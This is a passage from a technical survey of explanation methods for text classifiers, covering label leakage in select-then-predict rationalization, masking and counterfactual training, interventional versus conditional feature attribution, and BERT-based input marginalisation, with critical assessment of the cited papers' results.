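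*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses competing selectors instead. To find evidence for "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and a rival picks words from negative ones. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell their selections apart. Training rewards the first selector when the discriminator succeeds and the rival when the discriminator fails.

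If the first selector keeps full stops, the rival can keep them too, because negative reviews also contain them, and the discriminator can't tell their selections apart. But suppose "superb" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The first selector can then keep it in 20% of its reviews, but the rival can keep it in only 2%. The first selector therefore does best by keeping words that are much more common in positive reviews.

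The proof ignores word order and assumes that words occur independently once the label is fixed, so it doesn't cover phrases such as "not bad". In a comparison that Liu, Wang and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, overlap with human highlights (F1) was higher than for Lei and colleagues' system on appearance (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but lower on aroma (40.1 versus 57.3).

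Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a shared encoder as a remedy. The selector and predictor use the same layers to turn text into numbers, and each adds only a small final layer. Because the shared layers must also process full texts for the selector, they are less able to specialise in recognising a code. To test this, the researchers first trained the selector to encode the label by keeping or dropping the first word.

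| Strength of the planted code | System | Accuracy | Overlap with human highlights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 63% | Separate encoders | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| about 63% | Shared encoder | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| about 75% | Separate encoders | 87.6% | 8.8 |
| about 75% | Shared encoder | 84.8% | 51.0 |

The strength of the planted signal is how often it matched the label. With separate encoders, the stronger signal ruined the rationales but left accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy does not reveal this failure.

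The theory behind the shared encoder is weaker than this experiment. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the predictor must give the same output for any two rationales made of uninformative words, such as a comma and a full stop. They assume that training reaches a perfect solution. They also infer that two internal representations are equal because a linear layer gives the same output for both, but a linear layer can map different inputs to the same output.

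### The problem in clean data and pretrained models

Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a false correlation even when the dataset has none, as with the full stop that appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews. In one experiment, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these nearly random fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little evidence for the label.

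The 95% accuracy probably reflects memorisation rather than encoding, because a selector that ignores the label cannot encode it, and accuracy was much worse on new reviews. The 58% may also be low partly because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor can reward a selector for meaningless choices during training, which is how a selector could start to encode the label.

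One remedy adds a second selector, called the attacker, which learns to pick words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give every label equal probability when it sees the attacker's selections.

The attacker might also pick real evidence, such as a word of praise in a negative review. Liu, Niu and colleagues assume that praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, a given word of praise appears equally often with the targets 1 and 0.5 during training, and the predictor learns to output their average, 0.75, which still means "positive".

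With this remedy, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about the rate expected by chance. Overlap with human highlights rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer-review comparisons with Lei and colleagues' system. For reviews of hotel service, overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.5% to 97.0%. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise.

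Pretraining seems to make degeneration worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with GRUs, an older and much smaller kind of network, in Lei and colleagues' system. On beer aroma, overlap with human highlights was 41.8 for a one-layer GRU, 44.9 for a three-layer GRU and only 32.0 for BERT. In 47.7% of test reviews, BERT predicted the right label from a rationale that overlapped the human one by at most 20% and was at least 30% punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions. With the 30% threshold raised to 50%, the figure was 12.4%.

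Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to attention mixing information between words. They found that the representations of a sentence's words become much more alike in a pretrained model's last layer, which makes it hard for a selector using that layer to distinguish "superb" from a comma. They therefore build the selector from the first seven of BERT's twelve layers, where the representations are still distinct, and drop irrelevant words in two stages. The remaining layers form the predictor, which also trains on full texts. Overlap on aroma rose from 32.0 to 64.0, and accuracy rose from 84% to 85.5%.

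In this design, the predictor needs to receive the kept words themselves, not the selector's representations of them. By the seventh layer, the representation of a full stop may already contain information from "superb" and "moving", so passing it on could give the predictor information about those words even if they were dropped. Overlap with human highlights would not reliably reveal such a leak, because the selector could keep exactly the words that people mark while the predictor relied on information from the dropped words.

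## Must edited texts resemble the training data?

One argument against cutting a question to "did" was that a model's response to such an unfamiliar input reveals little about how it handles full questions. Most edits raise the same doubt to some degree. If it is justified, explanation methods should avoid edits that produce unfamiliar texts, or developers should make such texts familiar by training their models on them.

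### Lost information or unfamiliar input

A common way to check an explanation of an image model's output is to remove the pixels the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy may fall because the model has lost information it needed, or because the damaged images are so unlike its training images that it does badly whatever they contain.

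Hooker and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, shows how large the second effect can be. A network that classified 76.68% of intact images correctly got only 0.5% right after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. When they trained new networks on images altered the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the necessary information, but the original network could not use it.

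Hase and colleagues reply that no such ambiguity exists for a single trained model. The investigator replaced some features and changed nothing else, so the edit caused the change in output. The model might have answered differently if its training data had included inputs like the edited one, but training on different data would have produced a different model.

The reply is right that the edit caused the change, but it doesn't establish which part of the edit mattered. Replacing "superb" with a mask symbol both removes praise and adds a mask. An investigator can separate the two effects without retraining the model, for instance by masking an unimportant word in the same sentence. If that lowers the confidence just as much, the original drop is little evidence that "superb" mattered. Some of the ambiguity that worried Hooker and colleagues therefore remains even for one fixed model.

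### What people expect an explanation to show

Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar edits are a problem, but they want a stronger argument for avoiding them. They borrow an idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes the causes of a model's decision from the behaviour that people read into an explanation. An explanation is "socially misaligned" if people think it conveys one kind of information but it conveys another. A select-then-predict system misleads people in this way if its selector chooses the label before the words.

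Their argument about edits runs roughly as follows.

1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat words as evidence for or against a label.
2. The score depends on the model's output for edited texts.
3. If the training data contained nothing like the edited texts, the data did not teach the model how to respond to them. Its response depends largely on other factors, such as its random initial weights and its designer's settings.
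4. The score therefore partly reflects those factors, and it misleads people who expect it to reflect what the model learned.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model that someone has trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word in a one-word text always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol. The importance of any word is then

f(y | word) − f(y | mask)

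and no training example taught the model what label a lone mask should have. The table shows two versions of such a classifier, with invented numbers. They started from different random weights and agree on every real word, but one gives a lone mask a 0.50 probability of being positive and the other gives it 0.90.

| Word | Label and confidence | Importance if the mask gets 0.50 | Importance if the mask gets 0.90 |
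|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive, 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| decent | positive, 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| dreadful | negative, 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The two classifiers give the same output for any text that contains words, yet the scores suggest that the second relies heavily on criticism and hardly at all on praise, and that "decent" even counts against a positive label. The words within each label rank the same in both columns because the method subtracts one number from all of them, so a user who only wants that ranking is unaffected here. In a longer text, each edit leaves different text behind, so the ranking can change too.

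### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is a claim about people, which Hase and colleagues suggest without a survey to support it. By "people" they mean a typical person who has heard these methods described, as they usually are, as identifying the features "important" to a decision. They accept that different groups will read the explanations differently. A developer looking for faults might be glad to learn that a classifier treats a lone mask as positive. A survey could show users the score of −0.10 for "decent", ask what they conclude, and then tell them where the number came from. Most would probably withdraw their conclusion, but that is a guess.

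The third premise has better evidence. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked every word of the test texts, so that classifiers could use only the length. A classifier can then usually do no better than choose the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse, so they had not learned how to respond when the words were missing.

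But the premise is easy to overstate. BERT first learned language from masked text, so its response to a mask draws on that training, though not on any sentiment labels. Longpre and colleagues' remnants were similar across models with different random starts, so initial weights don't fully determine how models respond to fragments. Hase and colleagues also point out that random starts and settings affect predictions on ordinary texts. The difference between ordinary and unfamiliar texts is one of degree. To measure it, one could train many copies of a model and check whether their explanations disagree more when the edits are unfamiliar.

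A more basic objection is that a model's behaviour on odd text is still its behaviour. If someone types "superb moving" into a review classifier, the classifier outputs "positive". This objection seems right, and it means that no edit is illegitimate in itself. But the result directly supports only the claim that the model labels those two words positive. To explain the label of the full review, an investigator must also assume that the words had a similar effect in the review, and that assumption is weaker the less the fragment resembles a review.

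The argument also needs some way to tell which texts are unfamiliar to a model. Hase and colleagues could do this fairly easily because they trained each classifier on one dataset and counted anything outside that data as unfamiliar. But when a generative model is trained on much of the web, its training data includes search queries, hasty notes, forms with blanks and badly scanned pages. "Superb moving" may be quite ordinary in such data, though perhaps as a search query and not as a review with seven words missing.

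Resembling the training data is also not enough. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves a familiar sentence, but the deletion reverses the meaning and doesn't isolate what "not" contributed.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have had a similar dispute. Many of their methods remove a feature by averaging the model's output over other values the feature could take. An interventional average draws those values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining features. A conditional average draws them only from cases that match the input on the remaining features.

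Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features that always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the value of the first feature and ignores the second. In a text version of this example, the first feature is whether a review contains "superb" and the second is whether it contains an exclamation mark. Half of all reviews contain both and the rest contain neither. For a review with both, the output is 1, and the averages are as follows.

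| Features kept | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "superb" | 1 | 1 |
| exclamation mark | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only when the method keeps the exclamation mark and nothing else. Every review with an exclamation mark also contains "superb", so the conditional average is 1. The interventional average does not account for that link, so it is 0.5, the share of all reviews that contain "superb".

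The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. For the exclamation mark, it is

conditional: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.25

interventional: [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0

"Superb" gets 0.25 under the conditional rule and 0.5 under the interventional one.

Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.25 for the exclamation mark as an error, because the model never uses the mark. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of how the things they describe are related in the world. One can change one input and leave the rest alone, and the interventional average measures the effect of doing so. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package. That theory called for conditional averages, and the package used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation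 was the right method.

A drawback of the interventional average is that it runs the model on a review with an exclamation mark but no "superb", and no such review exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that such inputs can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features. Covert and colleagues also favor the conditional average, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability.

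The two rules serve different purposes. Suppose a second model outputs the exclamation mark feature and ignores "superb". It agrees with the first model on every existing review. Conditional averages give both models the same explanation, while interventional averages swap the two features' scores. The difference between the models doesn't matter to someone who wants to know which features of reviews go with praise, but it matters a lot to someone who worries that publicists will add exclamation marks to bad reviews.

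Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw the same distinction and argue that the choice depends on the application. An applicant refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, following the order of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the amount the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average.

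A biologist who searches for the genes behind a drug response cares about the data. Using measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did. Conditional scores can also expose indirect dependence. When a model predicted mortality without using body mass index, they still gave the index credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use them in the same way to look for traces of a sensitive feature that a developer has removed. For most uses of explanation, though, Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend being true to the model.

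The distinction also affects how to interpret another experiment by Hooker and colleagues. They made an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly. They took this as evidence that a test without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But all 16 features contained noise from a shared source, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel the noise in the four. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the best predictor subtracts the second from the first. The model then depends on the second feature, even though that feature alone contains no information about the label. So a ranking that put the 12 first was not completely wrong about which features the model depended on, although it was wrong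 about which ones contained information about the label.

The question "Why did this classifier call this review positive?" is about the model, so it favours interventions, including ones that separate words that usually occur together. Hase and colleagues' argument is compatible with this, because it requires only that training taught the model how to respond to the edited text, not that a person might have written it. A developer can meet that requirement by changing the training rather than the edits.

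### Training on texts with words removed

Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training. It adds the following steps to ordinary training.

1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
3. Choose the tokens to keep at random and remove the others, using the same replacement function that the explanations will use.
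4. Give each copy its original's label, and train on the originals and copies together.

The fragments are random because a search for the most informative ones would be far too slow during training.

Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 percentage points on average. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on Evidence Inference, a set of medical trial reports. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, accuracy rose by 0.06 points. On texts with words removed, the models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models.

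The explanations, however, scored worse. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset in the main results, from 55.78 to 31.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38 on SNLI. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to find edits that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned to handle edited text. They warn against preferring ordinary models for being "more easily explained".

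That is probably part of the explanation, but counterfactual training also changes what the model relies on. If a positive review contains "superb" and an exclamation mark, a copy that keeps only the exclamation mark still has the label "positive", so a model that used to ignore exclamation marks can now lower its loss by using them. With enough such copies, it will output 1 for the exclamation mark alone, as in the conditional column of the table. More generally, a model minimises its expected loss on a fragment by predicting how often texts that leave this fragment have each label. Counterfactual training thus pushes the model's outputs towards these frequencies in the data. Comprehensiveness would fall for this reason too, because the new model has learned to use whatever evidence is left.

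Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a similar method, masked fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. They report no loss of accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks.

They also tested whether the masked texts had become familiar to the models. Random masking in training may not prepare a model for an explanation method's masks, because a method that always hides the strongest evidence leaves unusual texts. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then masked the test texts in the order given by each explanation method and checked statistically whether the activations fell outside the recorded range. Only the models with masked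 fine-tuning passed consistently. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

### Faithfulness to a set of interventions

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has moved masking into the first stage of training and made it part of a definition. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a given model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It must satisfy two conditions:

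- agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ;
- validity: the developers trained the model on the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularised it for them.

Whether leave-one-out scores satisfy the agreement condition depends on the family of edits. For the review with "superb" and "moving", the scores were 0.04 and 0.02. They match the effects of single deletions exactly, so they satisfy the condition if the family contains only those edits. If it also contains the deletion of both words, the scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.06, but the observed fall was 0.35. The difference exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the scores violate the condition. Neither family is valid unless the classifier's training included texts with gaps.

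Stating the family of edits is an improvement, but the definition does not say which families are worth choosing, so a method could pass easily with a family that only masks commas. Validity also depends on what the training covered, not on what the model learned from it, so training on fragments with random labels would satisfy the definition as worded.

The company's model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by masked diffusion. Most language models instead learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and nothing in that training corresponds to a missing word.

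1. Draw a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t.
3. Train the model to recover the hidden tokens from the visible ones.

Steerling-8B draws a separate masking rate for each block of text, so it processes heavily and lightly masked passages side by side. The resulting mask still indicates that a token belongs there, and the model's whole task is to predict which one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' description of the mask as a learned representation of "no information at this position" is therefore a little too strong. If the model can predict the word, as with "Houston" in Beyoncé's biography, masking it will have little effect.

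Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also score input tokens with a method that relies on inputs the model was not trained on. The method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the real token's embedding and averages the gradient along the way. The model was trained on the two ends of this line, but the points in between are blends of a mask and a word, which no training text contains. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues nevertheless write that the model was trained on the states along the path. By their own validity condition, it would be safer to replace each token with the mask outright and measure the change, which requires one run per token.

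On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. A model trained this way can therefore still be useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much the masking itself affects scores, because the models also differ in data, compute and other parts of their design.

### Is it still the same model?

One objection to all these methods is that they explain a different model. Someone who asks why a classifier rejected an application wants to know about that classifier, not about a related model with special training. Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks they retrain are not the ones whose explanations they assess. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to EVAL-X's separate evaluator.

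Madsen, Reddy and Chandar propose deploying the specially trained model. The objection then no longer applies, because investigators test the same model that people use. This is good advice for a small classifier, since masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on their 16 datasets. The fine-tuning may change which words the model relies on, but the explanation will still be about the words that the deployed model relies on.

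This answer does not help an auditor, a customer or a researcher who has to explain a model that already exists. For models that follow instructions, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest instead stating in the prompt that the text may contain redacted passages marked "[REDACTED]". This does not change the weights and works through a text-only service. However, it adds an instruction that the original prompt lacked, so the unedited text should carry the same notice when the two outputs are compared.

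If a second version of a model is trained on masked texts, its explanations may not apply to the original. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues note that models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same input. Checking that the two versions agree on ordinary texts would not be enough, because the model that used "superb" and the model that used exclamation marks also agreed on every review.

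## Replacing words with fluent alternatives

An auditor who cannot retrain a classifier can still try to avoid giving it unfamiliar inputs by replacing words instead of leaving gaps. The explanation method can use a language model to generate words that fit the context, so that the classifier always receives a plausible sentence.

### Averaging over likely words

Two research groups proposed nearly the same method in 2020. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) scores each word of a text x as follows.

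1. Put a mask symbol in the word's place and have BERT estimate how probable every word in its vocabulary is there.
2. Insert each candidate word w in turn and run the classifier on the resulting sentence.
3. Average the classifier's confidence over the candidates, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the confidence for the original text.

For the word in position i,

average = Σ p(w | rest of x) × f(y | x with w in position i)

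score = f(y | x) − average

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001. They also convert both confidences to log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) subtracts the plain probabilities, as in the formula above, and estimates the average from 100 sampled words.

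The methods are meant to stop unimportant words from scoring highly just because removing them damages the sentence. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", BERT gives the second comma a high probability. Replacing it with "not" would cut the classifier's confidence from 0.979 to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so the comma's score is close to zero. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text "negative". Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would lower this classifier's confidence in "positive" even if it had never learned what the word means. Replacing the word with likely alternatives, such as "classic" and "failure", avoids this problem.

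Comparing a word with its alternatives can also reveal subtle differences in meaning. In a review that calls a film "a bit disappointing", Kim and colleagues' method counts "bit" as evidence against the label "negative", because alternatives such as "very" would make the review harsher.

But the replacement words can themselves change the prediction. Harbecke and Alt explain why a classifier correctly labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Of the seven methods they compare, only their own two give "forced" a high score. When BERT replaces "forced" with "warm" or "beautiful", the classifier switches to "positive" with a confidence above 0.999, even though "condescending" is still there. The high score therefore partly measures the praise BERT added, just as the 0.92 for "dull and lifeless" partly measured added criticism. Across three tasks, the average correlation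 between Harbecke and Alt's scores and deletion scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.60.

### Decisive words that score almost nothing

Suppose that a classifier's confidence is 0.95 with the original word and 0.10 with any other, and that BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.99. These numbers are invented. The average is then

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.9415

and the score is 0.95 − 0.9415 = 0.0085, although changing the word would reverse the prediction. The reason is that the original word is itself one of the candidates. If its probability is p, the score simplifies to

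(1 − p) × (confidence with the word − average confidence with the others)

The same drop of 0.85 therefore gives a score of 0.425 when p is 0.5, 0.085 when p is 0.9 and 0.0085 when p is 0.99.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT's first guess for a masked word was the original for 49% of words in film reviews, about 60% in SNLI sentence pairs and 65% in MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions with long passages. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of at least 0.81, which limits a typical score for these words to 0.19. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", for example, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997.

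Pham and colleagues write that such words always score near zero, which is a little too strong. The limit applies to differences in probability, but log-odds magnify differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. In the invented example, the log-odds score is 0.24. If the classifier's original confidence were 0.9999 instead of 0.95, the score would be 6.5, although the word would be just as predictable and hardly more decisive. Fine-tuned classifiers are often that confident, so log-odds scores can depend heavily on how close the original confidence is to 1.

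### An error, or the answer to another question?

The averaged score measures how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already suggests. If the context makes the word almost certain, the word adds almost nothing, so 0.0085 is the correct score. This is the conditional average from the dispute over tabular data, applied to one word. In the example where "superb" and an exclamation mark always occur together, any replacement for "superb" drawn from the data would be "superb" again, so the word would score zero even for the model that uses only that word.

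Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, adopt this reading for generative models. They use the language model's own probabilities instead of BERT's, and score a prompt token by

log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

They treat a score near zero as ambiguous and resolve it with the entropy of the candidate words. Low entropy means that the rest of the prompt implies the token, while high entropy means that many other tokens would fit and the choice hardly affects the response. Input marginalisation would be much easier to interpret if it reported each word's predictability, which BERT has already computed, beside its score.

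However, the low score is misleading for someone who wants to know what a particular classifier relies on, because "hot" can score close to zero whether the classifier ignores the word or depends on it entirely. Pham and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of a film-review classifier's last layer with random numbers. Leave-one-out scores changed sign for 71.4% of words, and input marginalisation scores for 62.3%. Input marginalisation scores also changed less in size. An explanation should change when the classifier does, so this counts against input marginalisation, though the difference is moderate.

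One remedy is to leave the original word out of the average and rescale the other probabilities. The score in the invented example then becomes 0.85. Pham and colleagues object that if the original word has a probability of nearly 1, all the others are implausible, so replacing it again produces unfamiliar inputs. This happens with "hot" in "hot air balloons", where BERT's second choice is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. The problem is smaller where several words fit.

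Pham and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to replace the whole phrase. "Hot" is easy to predict when "air balloons" follows it, but "hot air balloons" is harder to predict as a whole because people can prepare many things for takeoff. Kim and colleagues' formula extends to several words, with BERT predicting each in turn.

Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the classifier's confidence across the candidates. In the invented example it is about 0.085, ten times the score. It shows that the position matters, but it does not depend on which word the author wrote there.

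### No advantage over deleting one word

Kim and colleagues tested their importance scores by replacing the top-ranked words of 700 film-review sentences, up to 20% of each, with words sampled from BERT. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. The area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.528 for zero embeddings and 0.517 for a symbol that stands for unknown words. They did not include plain deletion in the comparison.

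Pham and colleagues added it, and ran the test both with BERT's replacements and with deletions.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| SNLI | BERT replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method gets the top score when the test edits text the way that method does. Covert and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Pham and colleagues point out that the metrics comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be biased in the same way.

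They therefore turned to four other measures, though not every measure covered all three datasets. One was the randomisation test. Two followed Hooker and colleagues in retraining after the top-ranked words had been removed from the training data, either by deleting them or by replacing them with BERT's suggestions. Deleting 10% of the words from the film reviews lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out's ranking and to 76.2% with input marginalisation's, so leave-one-out had found slightly more informative words. Both methods did far better than deleting random words, which left accuracy at 89.2%. The difference between the two methods had a p-value of 0.037, but the other five comparisons showed no significant difference, and one such result in six could easily be luck.

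The last measure was overlap with human highlights, which reflects plausibility more than faithfulness. Leave-one-out had the higher F1 on all three datasets. The difference was small on film reviews (0.534 versus 0.519) and large on MultiRC (0.232 versus 0.093), whose texts average 299 tokens. Long contexts make words easier to predict, so the formula can be expected to produce low scores there.

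Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation is better than leave-one-out. One reason they give, besides the problem of predictable words, is that deleting one word does little damage. Deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, while BERT's replacements lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2. Since fluent replacements had little damage to prevent, and input marginalisation also needs several classifier runs per word, deletion is the better default for single words in classifiers of this kind.

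The results of testing explanations for newer models still depend on the edit. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how often the words that an explanation selects preserve a prediction better than random words do. They either deleted the remaining words or replaced them with words from other texts. For a Llama-3.2 model on SNLI, words selected by attention beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Across seven models and four tasks, changing the edit moved 5 of 28 attention results across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence. However, the replacements are not fluent either (one example reads "gorgeous a seductive an"), so the comparison is between two kinds of broken text.

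### Infilling helps when many words are missing

LIME's edited copies lowered accuracy by 16.4 points on film reviews and 25.7 on SNLI, far more than single deletions did. Pham and colleagues therefore had BERT fill every gap in each copy with its top prediction, and left the rest of LIME unchanged.

This time infilling helped. After retraining without the top-ranked 30% of words, accuracy (lower is better) was 70.8% for the infilled version and 77.5% for ordinary LIME. The infilled version did better in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one. A match between method and test can't fully explain this, because the infilled version also did better when the test deleted words. Overlap with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557.

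These results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that fluent replacements are worth the extra effort when the edit would otherwise remove much of the text. That would also explain why Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw no benefit from BERT's replacements in MExGen, which limits how many units may be missing at once.

When BERT's first choice is the original word, infilled LIME records that word as absent even though the copy still contains it. The copy then counts as a removal that had no effect on the prediction, which lowers the word's coefficient in the linear fit.

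### Controlled infills and free paraphrase

Large language models can write much more natural replacements than BERT, but they can also rewrite a sentence beyond recognition. In *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates whole new sentences for LIME's linear fit. The procedure ensures that these sentences cover every label, and they may use words that the original lacks. The method can therefore show which new words would matter, which deletion cannot do.

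Paraphrasing a text makes it hard to tell which change had which effect. A paraphrase of "A slow start, but a superb and moving film" might be "It drags early on, yet this is a wonderful, touching picture". If the classifier's confidence changes, the cause could be "drags", "wonderful", the new word order or the more formal "yet". More paraphrases help only if they separate the changes. If every paraphrase that drops "superb" also drops "moving", and confidence falls by 0.4 each time, the data determine only the sum of the two words' coefficients, so 0.4 and 0 fit as well as 0.2 and 0.2.

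*LIME-LLM* restricts the language model to filling gaps:

- The method first chooses which words to keep, and the language model must copy those exactly.
- Each choice of words produces one text, so each row of digits in the linear fit corresponds to one edit.
- For half of the texts, called neutral infills, the language model must preserve the predicted label.
- For the other half, called boundary infills, it must push the text towards a different label. These edits favour words that seem important in advance, and the prompt forbids synonyms, so that "terrible" does not merely become "poor".

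The method uses only 20 texts per explanation, all from one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluation uses BERT classifiers and 150 texts, 50 each from film reviews, HateXplain (offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The main score is the probability that a word people marked ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5. Unlike the other methods, integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals.

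| Method | Film reviews | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LLiMe scores below chance, which is about 0.5, on all three datasets, and LIME does on two. The paper reports improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%, but the largest come from comparisons with these below-chance scores. Reversing LIME's ranking on CoLA would raise its score from 0.255 to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Perhaps the attributions had the wrong sign or were for the wrong label. Until someone explains these results, the comparison with integrated gradients is more informative. LIME-LLM's advantage there is 0.016 to 0.058, on 50 texts per dataset. LLiMe's score on HateXplain is also hard to interpret because the method produced no valid explanation for 86% of the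 posts, probably due to safety filters.

Telling the language model which label to aim for creates a deeper problem. Suppose the method removes "start" from the film review and asks for a negative text. The language model might write "A slow disaster, but a superb and moving film". If confidence falls, the linear fit attributes the fall to "start", although "disaster" caused it. Choosing seemingly important words for the boundary infills reduces such mistakes, but then the prior guess about which words matter shapes the result. "Superb" will tend to be absent from the negative texts and present in the neutral ones, so it gets a high coefficient partly because of the design.

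A high score against human highlights may therefore partly reflect which words the language model itself associates with sentiment. The researchers also refined their prompts on separate texts with marked words, an advantage that LIME and integrated gradients did not have. When they replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 and kept the same classifiers, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain, both below the scores for integrated gradients. A useful control would be to run the procedure on a classifier known to ignore sentiment words and check whether the procedure still highlights them.

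### Fluent text or a single cause

LIME-LLM's rule that kept words must stay the same is sound, but it can conflict with the demand for fluency, because words in a sentence depend on each other. For example, an investigator might test the effect of "neither" in the review "Neither the script nor the acting is any good" by replacing it with "both", but the sentence would then be ungrammatical unless "nor" changed too.

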